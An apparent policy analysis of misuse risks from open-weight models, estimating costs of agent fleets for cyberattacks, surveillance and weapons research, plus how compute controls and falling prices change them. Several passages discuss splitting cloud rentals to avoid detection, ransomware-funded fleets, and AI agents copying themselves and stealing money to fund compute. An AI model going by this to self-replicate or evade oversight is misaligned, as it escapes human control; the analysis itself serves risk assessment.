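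Social media companies can also act against accounts without knowing which model wrote the posts. When X said it had found Chinese bots stirring up opposition to American data centres, Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts and found that none had any engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. He thought X had probably suspended them before they could build a following.

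These operations mostly involved states or paid contractors. A weak actor gets the same cheap text but usually has no front organisation or contacts at news outlets, so he has even more trouble finding readers. CSIS points out that most extremist propaganda fails for similar reasons, but it describes an exception in the first hours after an attack, when people are frightened and looking for news, and false claims spread quickly. A fake photograph or recording might then reach an audience without a network behind it. If closed services refuse to imitate a real politician or invent an atrocity, an open image or voice model could give one person an ability he would otherwise lack, when it would do the most damage.

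### Measuring ability and concealment separately

Releasing a model's weights can give an actor a new ability or let him use an existing one without anyone watching. The evidence so far suggests that open weights mainly help propagandists hide what they do, while open image models give sexual abusers both new abilities and concealment. Assessors should estimate the two effects separately because they call for different evidence and different defences.

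An assessor can measure new ability with an uplift trial that compares the open-weight model with the best tool already available. The trial should measure an outcome as close to the harm as possible, such as the share of phishing recipients who enter a password on a harmless test page, or the share of pitched propaganda articles that editors accept. If the existing tool is a closed service, the assessor should test it with its safeguards on, since that is the version a criminal can buy. Testing it again with the safeguards off would show how much of the difference comes from refusals and how much from the quality of the models.

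Only a few authorised bodies can lawfully run such a test for child abuse images. The British government plans to let designated organisations test whether models can produce them. Elsewhere, assessors must rely on counts from before and after a release. A group such as the IWF could make those counts more reliable by searching the same websites with the same effort every month, so that a rise would not simply reflect a wider search.

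Concealment depends on how quickly a closed service catches the activity and what happens to the person afterwards. If an account has a constant chance of being banned each day, then:

average days before a ban = 1 ÷ daily chance of a ban

Suppose that chance is 5% a day, so an account lasts 20 days on average, and opening a new one takes a day. A propagandist would lose about one day in 21, so switching to an open model would increase his output by only about 5%. Someone making abuse images would have a 64% chance of being detected within 20 days (1 − 0.95^20), and detection may mean prison. He would value the concealment of an open model far more than the propagandist would, which fits the warnings on offender forums.

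The ban rate is hard to observe. A developer could publish how long offending accounts were active before it closed them, but those records would leave out the accounts it never found. It would be better for outside testers, with the developer's permission, to imitate known fraud or propaganda accounts and record how many remain open each week. The real cases suggest detection can be slow. The Iranian articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

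The assessor should also check whether a ban ends the activity. Chinese operators carried on with other tools after ChatGPT refused to help them, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. If banned users return within days or move to another service, open weights give them little extra freedom, because the bans weren't stopping them.

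A provider can use its records to inform the authorities as well as to ban users. The Russian operators' reports to their superiors revealed their front organisation and its methods, and OpenAI passed information about both campaigns to the authorities. If the operators had written those reports with a local model, they might not have reached any more readers, but OpenAI would have had nothing to pass on. An assessor could estimate that loss by counting how many investigations into each kind of harm began with a tip from an AI company.

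## Harms that need thousands of AI agents running at once

A weak actor can afford to produce fake images, scam messages and articles because he can make them one at a time. Some other harms need thousands of agents working at once, and the weights alone are of little use to him for these because he would also have to pay to run the agents. Running ten thousand agents on Kimi K3 costs about $648,000 a day, or roughly $65 per agent.

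The table gives rough costs for four such harms at K3's list prices. The scales are assumptions, not estimates of any real project.

| Harm | Assumed scale | Cost of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 10,000 agents for a year | $237 million |
| Research on new weapons | 1,000 agents for a year | $24 million |
| Surveillance of a population | The messages of 10 million people for a year | $146 million |
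| A sustained cyber campaign | Break-ins at 10,000 weakly defended organisations | $5.6 million |

### What the agents would do

In automated AI research, agents would think of ways to improve a model, write the code, run experiments and use the results to choose the next ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers. It suggests that even a tenfold overall speedup would fit ten years of progress into one.

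On the same assumptions, two agents would do the work of 200 researchers, and running two agents seems within reach of a small group. But the agents would soon have to wait for experiments to finish, and experiments need their own computing power. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and cites an estimate of $1.3 billion for the company's total infrastructure. A weak actor also has little reason to attempt this, since he can wait a few months for someone else to publish a better model.

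A person who wants to copy a known weapon may need only a few long conversations with a model. Inventing a new one is more like running a research institute, with agents reading the literature, proposing designs, simulating them and studying the failures. More agents could try more designs, but somebody would still have to build and test them, which a small group without factories or laboratories could not do. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even if a superintelligent AI worked out how to build a national missile defence, the speed of construction could depend on the country's existing industry.

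Biology is a possible exception, because a pathogen that spreads by itself doesn't need mass production. A project that needed only 20 agents for two months would cost about $78,000, which is more than most people acting alone have, but an organised group could afford it. The laboratory work would probably be harder than paying for the agents.

Surveillance needs a lot of computing because people produce so much to read and watch. If each person reads, writes or says 10,000 words a day, that is about 13,000 tokens, which cost 4 cents at K3's price for new input. For 10 million people, the bill is $400,000 a day. Video costs far more. At one frame a second and 250 tokens a frame, a single camera costs $65 a day. A government could cut these costs greatly by having a small, cheap model check everything and pass only the suspicious parts to a better one.

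A stalker can easily afford the 4 cents a day it costs to have a model read one person's messages. He can't monitor a whole city, mainly because he has no access to its phone networks and cameras, and cheaper computing would not give him that access.

In a large cyber campaign, agents would break into thousands of organisations, keep their access for months and adapt when defenders responded. Having many agents helps because defenders warn one another, so an attacker who works through targets slowly gives the later ones time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about power and water systems, which can run on unpatched software for years or even decades.

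The $5.6 million in the table assumes that each break-in costs about $555, the earlier estimate for K3 on a small, undefended simulated network. That estimate is very uncertain, so the true total could be anywhere from about $1 million to $220 million. Unlike with the other three harms, a criminal running a cyber campaign can start with one victim and use the proceeds to pay for the next break-in.

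### What "Superintelligence Strategy" argues

The idea that a shortage of inference compute holds rogue actors back comes from LessWrong commenters discussing *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues make a somewhat different argument in the paper itself.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states do three things. First, they should deter one another from racing to build AI far more capable than people by threatening to sabotage any such project. Second, they should keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Third, they should stay competitive, for example by making AI chips at home. States need the second measure, which the paper calls nonproliferation, because terrorists are less predictable than states and harder to deter.

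The nonproliferation chapter covers both chips and weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, licensing every sale and sending inspectors to check that the chips are where their owners say they are. Chips could also report their location and stop working if moved to a forbidden country.

They want AI companies to secure model weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model out of principle. They think it implausible that companies could keep out the most capable states. Trying could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

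They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because release would give terrorists permanent access. They propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They don't oppose open weights in general and acknowledge clear benefits, including for safety research, but they want independent testing before the release of any model that might be dangerous.

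The commenter inferred that nobody can stop major states from building or stealing frontier AI, and that the only lasting advantage is therefore the amount of inference compute. The paper partly supports the claim about theft. But its chapter on deterrence describes how states could stop one another from building the most dangerous systems, so the paper evidently doesn't treat prevention as impossible.

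The paper supports the second part better, at least for competition between states. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country's power may come to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. If two countries have the same model, the one with more chips can run more agents. They also advise superpowers to compete over things like chip production instead of trying to be the only one with capable AI.

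That conclusion doesn't apply to terrorists. Much of the terrorist threat that Hendrycks and colleagues fear is AI giving step-by-step guidance on making a pathogen, which takes few tokens. That is why they want to control weights as well as chips. The commenter is right that inference compute limits rogue actors, but the paper does not treat it as the main limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that restricting chips substantially limits rogue actors, but their argument has a weakness, because someone can download a finished model instead of training one. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used for a model and its scores on standard tests, which is a good reason to think a terrorist group couldn't train a leading model itself.

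### Who has the computing

A few companies own most of the known AI computing power. In a 2025 study of about 500 large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that companies owned about 80% of the clusters' computing power. The United States had about 75% and China 15%. The study covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The largest cluster in the study, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. By the earlier estimate, a machine with eight B300 chips can run 32 copies of K3, or four per chip, at 50 tokens a second each. The table assumes four copies per chip for the leading company and $65 per agent per day for everyone else.

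| Actor | Resources | Agents it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 200,000 chips as fast as a B300 | About 800,000 continuously |
| Mid-sized firm | $10 million a year | About 420 all year |
| Small group | $50,000 | Two for a year |
| Loner | $1,000 | One for about two weeks |

The first figure is too high for Colossus in 2025, because its chips were slower than the B300, but the figure is in line with other estimates. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. If each agent needed a hundred times as much inference to do its best work, the small group in the table could run one agent for only about a week.

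States and large firms gain much more from open weights because they already have computing power or can pay for it. A government with 10,000 modern chips and no AI company of its own could download K3 and run about 40,000 agents without spending anything on training. A mid-sized firm could run 420 agents and adapt them to its own work. Companies use these models heavily. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models account for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

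How much a state gains from open weights also depends on what it could get without them. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, says that China, Russia and other authoritarian governments already use models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance, though it doesn't describe specific systems. China's government could presumably get these models from Chinese companies even if the weights were private. A smaller dictatorship with plenty of cameras but no leading AI developer would gain more from open weights. They barely help a criminal gang with mass surveillance, but they would probably help that dictatorship substantially.

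Defenders may benefit from the uneven distribution of computing power. The same post quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI. He thinks that by the time a dangerous open-weight model appears, governments will have an "army of superintelligences" that would probably find and stop any terrorists who used it. The post replies that this would take a worldwide surveillance system, which nobody has built and few AI leaders openly support, and that the risk from biological weapons is arriving before any such army. That objection is strong for biology. Kokotajlo's argument works better for large cyber campaigns, since a company with 800,000 agents can check a great deal of software before an attacker with a few dozen gets to it.

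### Renting, stealing and pooling computing

A weak actor who tries the simplest way round the cost, renting computers under a false name, still has to pay for them. The false name hides who he is, so it helps an actor who already has the money and would otherwise get caught.

Ten thousand agents need about 2,500 top-end chips, and a new customer who ordered that many from one company would attract attention. But the agents can run in different places because, as Ord notes, inference doesn't need the kind of large, centralised data centre that training does. An actor with enough money could spread the order over 100 accounts with about three machines each. None of these accounts would look unusual, so a cloud company that checks only for very large customers would miss the actor.

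Stealing computing power avoids the rental cost but is hard at this scale. A thief would need about 310 machines with eight B300s each to run 10,000 agents. Each owner would lose more than $2,000 a day in rental income and so would have reason to lock the thief out. He would have to keep replacing the machines he lost.

Computing power is easier to steal from home computers, and criminals have long controlled large numbers of infected ones. These computers can't run K3, which needs far more memory than they have, and splitting it among machines linked by home internet connections would make it extremely slow. But 10,000 infected gaming computers could each run a copy of a small model. That might be enough to send personalised scam messages, but it would be a poor way to do research or attack a well-defended network.

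Supporters of a cause could also pool their money. If 1,000 people gave $1,000 each, they could run 10,000 agents for about 37 hours. A group that large would have trouble keeping a secret. If each member had a 1% chance of telling the police, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.99^1000 = 99.996%

Stolen money is a more serious threat to the computing barrier. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. One billion dollars would pay for 10,000 agents for more than four years. North Korea is a state with trained hackers, so it isn't a weak actor, but a ransomware gang with $10 million could run the same number of agents for 15 days. Such a gang could afford a large cyber campaign using K3, so the shortage of computing is already a weak barrier for gangs.

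### Whether agents could pay for their own computing

If agents could earn more than they cost, even an actor with little money could start with a few and use the profits to run more. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a future AI that copies itself into scattered data centres and steals money to pay for larger projects. They also cite a real attempt that achieved nothing, in which someone instructed an early agent, ChaosGPT, to cause harm.

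At K3's prices, an agent that writes continuously has to earn more than $65 a day to make a profit. One ransom payment could cover that for years, so profit depends on how often victims pay. If a criminal's agents spend $555 on each successful break-in and one victim in 50 pays $50,000, he earns an average of $1,000 per break-in, and each round of attacks multiplies his money by about 1.8. Starting from $1,000, he would have more than the $4.5 million needed to run 10,000 agents for a week after 15 rounds. If only one victim in 100 paid, he would earn $500 per break-in and lose money.

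These payment rates are invented, but they show that the barrier could fail quite suddenly, because a small improvement in the agents' success rate could turn a loss into rapid growth. In practice, growth would be slower than calculated because ransom negotiations take time, the easiest victims run out, and the criminal has to turn the payments into money that a cloud company will accept. More attacks also give the police more evidence.

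The evidence that agents can do all this without people is incomplete. In AISI's tests, K3 and K3.1 Pro could sometimes take over a simulated company network, but the tests didn't include getting a victim to pay. In RepliBench, a separate set of tests that AISI published in April 2025, leading models could rent machines from cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies of themselves that would keep running reliably. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those results are weak evidence about what agents can do now.

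A criminal can also handle the tasks that are difficult for agents, such as opening accounts, negotiating with victims and laundering money, while the agents do the hacking. This is more plausible in the near term than a fleet of agents that runs itself, but the amount of work one person can do limits its growth.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a rule that would make it harder for agents to support themselves. Each agent would have an identifier linking it to a legally responsible person or company, and other agents would refuse to trade with any agent without one. This would work only if most businesses checked the identifiers, and it wouldn't stop a human criminal from registering agents through a front company.

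### Controls on chips, cloud services and hosts

Governments have few options once a developer has published a model's weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that the developer has lost control by then, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints". Khawam begins with a June 2026 case involving closed models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

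Nobody could have switched off a published model like that. The most practical places left to intervene are chip sales, compute rental, and the companies that host models for others.

American chip controls mainly target China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that they have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies, but they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive models. This is roughly what one would expect if a chip shortage limits how many agents a country can run more than it limits the quality of its best model.

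Companies and individuals can also easily avoid chip controls by renting access to chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing, points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that people can use AI chips remotely, without a computer in their basement. By February 2026, remote access had become "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't buy the chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

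The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to sell these chips to buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, out of concern that those buyers might pass them on. Many American companies operating in those five countries are exempt. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast a chip calculates and at what precision.

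An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The 2,500 newer chips needed to run 10,000 agents would be well above it. The 32 H100s on which Hyperstack ran K3 come to about 4% of the threshold. The rule could restrict a Chinese company that wants a large fleet, but it doesn't cover a person who rents one machine. It also doesn't apply to a criminal group in a country such as Britain, however much computing the group rents.

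The same rule removed the Biden administration's January 2025 export classification for model weights. The removal did not affect open weights, because the classification had covered only advanced closed models.

Identity checks on cloud customers would come closer to stopping a rogue group with money. The Commerce Department proposed reporting rules for cloud services, but they never took effect. If cloud companies had to verify their customers and share warnings, they might notice 100 new accounts that all ran the same modified model and paid from related sources. If only one company checked identities carefully, those customers would probably go to a competitor.

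Governments could also require companies that host open models to reject versions that don't refuse harmful requests, verify anyone who wants to run hundreds of agents, and monitor for attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest that closed models have strict safeguards for new anonymous accounts and fewer for verified researchers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but supports requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. American rules could cover Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies but would be harder to enforce against hosts abroad. Even incomplete rules could make large fleets harder to run, because an offshore host would find it easier to serve a few customers quietly than to find thousands of scarce chips for one of them.

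### Why these controls miss cheap harms

Controls on computing power work by detecting or preventing unusually heavy use. Someone who buys a million tokens of advice from K3 spends $15 and gets about 1/43,000 of the tokens that a fleet of 10,000 agents produces in a day. A cloud company can't identify him by the size of his bill, because many ordinary customers spend the same amount, and a threshold low enough to include him would require investigating almost everyone.

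Stricter chip licensing wouldn't help against misuse that takes a single conversation, but it might put a large fleet of agents beyond a ransomware gang's budget. If chip controls halved the world's chip supply and doubled the price of tokens, a $15 conversation would cost $30, and a fleet that cost $4.5 million a week would cost $9 million.

Companies that host open-weight models can do more than chip sellers to prevent harms that need little compute, because they can check what a customer asks the model as well as how much compute the customer buys. A host that screens requests could refuse to help with a pathogen even if the model no longer refuses. But the customer can avoid hosts by running the model on a rented machine or running a smaller model at home.

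## Estimating when an expensive harm becomes cheap

A fleet of agents that a weak actor can't afford today may cost him very little in a few years, and nobody will be able to recall the weights by then. An assessor who accepts a release because weak actors can't afford to carry out a harm should therefore estimate how long that will remain true.

### A formula for the date

years until affordable = log(cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

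The yearly fall is the factor by which the cost drops each year, so it is 10 if the cost drops to a tenth. Running 10,000 agents on Kimi K3 costs about $648,000 a day, so the cost has to fall 648-fold before an actor with $1,000 a day can afford it. That takes about 2.8 years if costs fall tenfold a year and 3.6 years if they fall sixfold.

Few weak actors have $1,000 a day. If the cost falls tenfold each year, an actor with $100 a day waits 3.8 years, only one year longer than an actor with $1,000 a day. Likewise, an assessor who gets the cost wrong by a factor of ten gets the date wrong by a year, but mistakes about the rate of decline matter more.

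The formula assumes that the model can do the task at all. K3.1 Pro failed all 12 attempts on AISI's best-protected network, and cheaper tokens alone might not have helped. The formula also assumes that the task gets no harder. If prices fall tenfold a year but better defences double the computing an attack needs each year, the attacker's cost falls only fivefold a year, and the estimate rises from 2.8 years to 4.

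### How fast prices are falling

The steepest recent estimate of the fall in AI costs comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

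That example is faster than average because prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows steadily between those rates, the price of a new ability falls 648-fold in about two and a half years. For an ability that is already two years old, the same fall takes 4.2 years. The rate also varied by subject, with games slowest at 7- to 10-fold a year and mathematics fastest at 16- to 19-fold, and none of the five benchmarks tests hacking.

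Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token falls 71% a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, puts the fall at about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last six months of that period. The table applies each rate to the fleet of 10,000 agents and the actor with $1,000 a day.

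| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Years until affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10-fold | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 4.0 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold | 5.2 |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 12.7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu estimates how prices change across the whole market for models of equal ability. A weak actor will look for the cheapest model that works, so the estimates that show prices falling faster describe his situation better.

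These estimates may still overstate how fast prices fall, because a cheap new model looks better than it is if its developer trained it on material containing the test questions. Zhu found signs of this in six benchmarks. Excluding those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in price under two of the three statistical methods. The same problem could affect Epoch AI's figure.

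An attacker also needs completed tasks rather than benchmark answers. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, although the data covered too few of the cheapest models to rule out a fall. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly because it includes retries, checking and human approval. A criminal can skip some of the approval, but he still pays for failed attempts. Another reader noted that investors may be subsidising today's prices. An actor who rents his own machine would be less affected if those subsidies ended.

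For a harm like the fleet, an assessor could reasonably plan for two and a half to five years, though Zhu's figure is a good reason not to present the early end as certain.

### Why training efficiency is a different measure

Some well-known estimates cover the cost of training a model, not of running it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would let a developer reach the same ability with about a sixth of the computing needed a year earlier.

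*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, compares several figures of this kind. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated a threefold yearly gain from the price of running models. The numbers are close, but someone who downloads finished weights doesn't pay for training, so only the price of running the model directly affects what he spends. Better training helps him later, if a developer uses it to publish a more capable small model.

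### When leading abilities reach a home computer

For harms that need only one good model, the important date may be when that model fits on a home computer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming chip that cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Kimi K3 matched a level that closed models had reached around April 2026. By Epoch's estimate, a model on a gaming computer should match K3 on benchmarks between October 2026 and April 2027.

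The early end of that range looks unlikely. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single chip was still 20 points behind the best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September, which is a lot to make up in a month. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the delay in practical ability may be longer than 6 to 12 months.

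New skills may reach open weights sooner than the average open-closed lag implies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) found that in each new era of AI, open models took half as long as before to match the first leading closed model. An assessor should then add the delay before a home computer can run a model with the skill, because a loner can get a gaming computer much more easily than an eight-chip machine.

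Running a model at home also avoids any checks by a host. This matters most for long technical conversations, which a host might notice and refuse, and hardly matters for the fleet.

### Which savings help an old model

Cheaper chips help anyone who has kept a copy of an old model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as speed. But demand also grew, and rents for the newest chips have more than doubled since October 2024. More capacity therefore doesn't guarantee a lower price for a weak actor, at least in the short term.

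Better agent software also works with old weights. Agent software is the program around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and divides a job into steps. If someone publishes a better version, people who already have the model can use it the same day. It can lower the cost per success by making each attempt shorter or more likely to work. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 10% lowers that cost as much as a tenfold fall in the price of tokens.

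Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a large model's answers to many questions. Weak actors benefit only after someone trains and publishes the smaller model, because distillation doesn't make the large one cheaper to run. Someone other than the original developer can do this, using a published model like K3 to supply the answers.

Using fewer tokens per task can make both old and new models cheaper to run. Agent software can save tokens on an existing model by stopping it from repeating work, but teaching a model to reason more briefly takes new or retrained weights. Toby Ord has argued that the training behind reasoning models mostly helps them use longer outputs, so their high running costs will persist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given ability still falls fast, and that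 the evidence about this kind of training is thin. Both can be right, since Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year even as the price of a fixed ability fell. The falling price helps actors who need only last year's ability, but not those who always need the best model.

New releases seem to account for most of the fall in prices so far. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports a fall of 14% a year, but weighted by use, prices rose about 11% a year because two popular models, one of them DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive. DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in the list price of an open model.

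If developers stopped publishing new models, the 648-fold fall would take roughly 5 to 13 years instead of 3 to 4. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and without those, hardware and competition would still produce a yearly fall of 1.7- to 3.3-fold. The delay would probably be shorter than this estimate, because some of the better algorithms are in software that old models can use.

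The same reasoning affects which release is responsible. If the fleet becomes affordable in 2029, a small model published in 2028 may be the main cause. An assessor judging K3 today should separately estimate how far cheaper hardware and better software will reduce the cost of running K3 itself. A government deciding whether to allow a whole series of releases should count the full decline in cost, including the part due to later models.

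### Ability that people may draw out later

An old model can also become more capable. About seven months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, researchers published a set of worked examples that could cheaply teach the model step-by-step reasoning. A test at release could not have included this method because it did not yet exist.

The LessWrong commenter who gave this example concluded from it that testing a model's present abilities is not enough, because what people can get a model to do will change, while publication is immediately irreversible. The commenter proposed judging releases by training compute and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on the grounds that a model that has learned a great deal in training may have abilities that nobody yet knows how to get it to use.

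That is a strong argument for testing with spare effort and repeating the tests, but training compute is a poor guide to specific dangers. A limit on training compute would have applied almost equally to the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models, although the filtered ones contained far less knowledge about dangerous biology. It also would not have distinguished K3's ability to attack networks from its weakness at writing exploits.

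A fixed limit on training compute also becomes outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer could reach it with an eighth as much after two years, and the dangerous model would fall below the limit. Another participant in the exchange doubted that policymakers would ever adopt perplexity, and noted that a limit on training compute would come too late for Llama 3. This participant preferred a limit based on what models can do, set before models can copy themselves and keep running without human help.

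Training compute is more useful as a clue to how much ability might remain hidden. An assessor could apply today's best methods to several older models and measure how far their scores have risen since release, then add the typical rise to a new model's score as a margin. Each danger should have its own margin, because training on reasoning may help a model plan a cyberattack without supplying missing knowledge about a pathogen.

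Hidden ability also matters less if a better model is already public. DeepSeek-R1 was cheaper to run than Llama and could already reason, so few people had a motive to upgrade Llama. The risk is greater when a model is far ahead of other open ones, or when later developers stop publishing weights or leave dangerous material out of their training data. In those cases, an old model may remain the best one available to criminals for years.

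### When to reopen an assessment

An assessor can set a price that triggers a review before the harm becomes affordable. For the fleet, a sensible trigger would be $10,000 a day, ten times the actor's budget. If the price fell 13-fold a year from today's level, it would reach the trigger around July 2028, and the actor could afford the fleet about 11 months later. If it fell 75-fold a year, the warning would be only about six months. The assessor should check prices every few months because they can fall in large steps. Zhu found that half of the total change over a year and a half came in two months, February and September 2025.

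Whatever the price, an assessor should also reopen the assessment if, for example, a small model matches the old one on the relevant danger test, a new training method sharply improves published models, or a host starts selling a version without refusals. Changes outside AI can matter as much. If a test showed that DNA suppliers were failing to flag orders they used to catch, an assessor would have to reconsider any verdict that relied on their screening.

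Evidence of real use should count for more than a forecast of what an actor could afford. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology to sophisticated inventions, and that many predicted threats remain hypothetical. A harm could therefore be affordable for years before anyone attempts it. But easy-to-use chatbots are the kind of technology terrorists prefer, and Juelich reports that Boko Haram has already made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Any assessment based on the assumption that insurgents would ignore such tools would now need to be revisited.

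A serious attack would call for an immediate review of the cost estimates. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. Assessors could write down similar predictions for each release, stating which model an attacker would use, how they would get access and roughly how much they would spend. If an assessor had assumed a rented cluster and investigators later found that the attacker had used a small model on a laptop, the assessor would know which other cost estimates to recheck.
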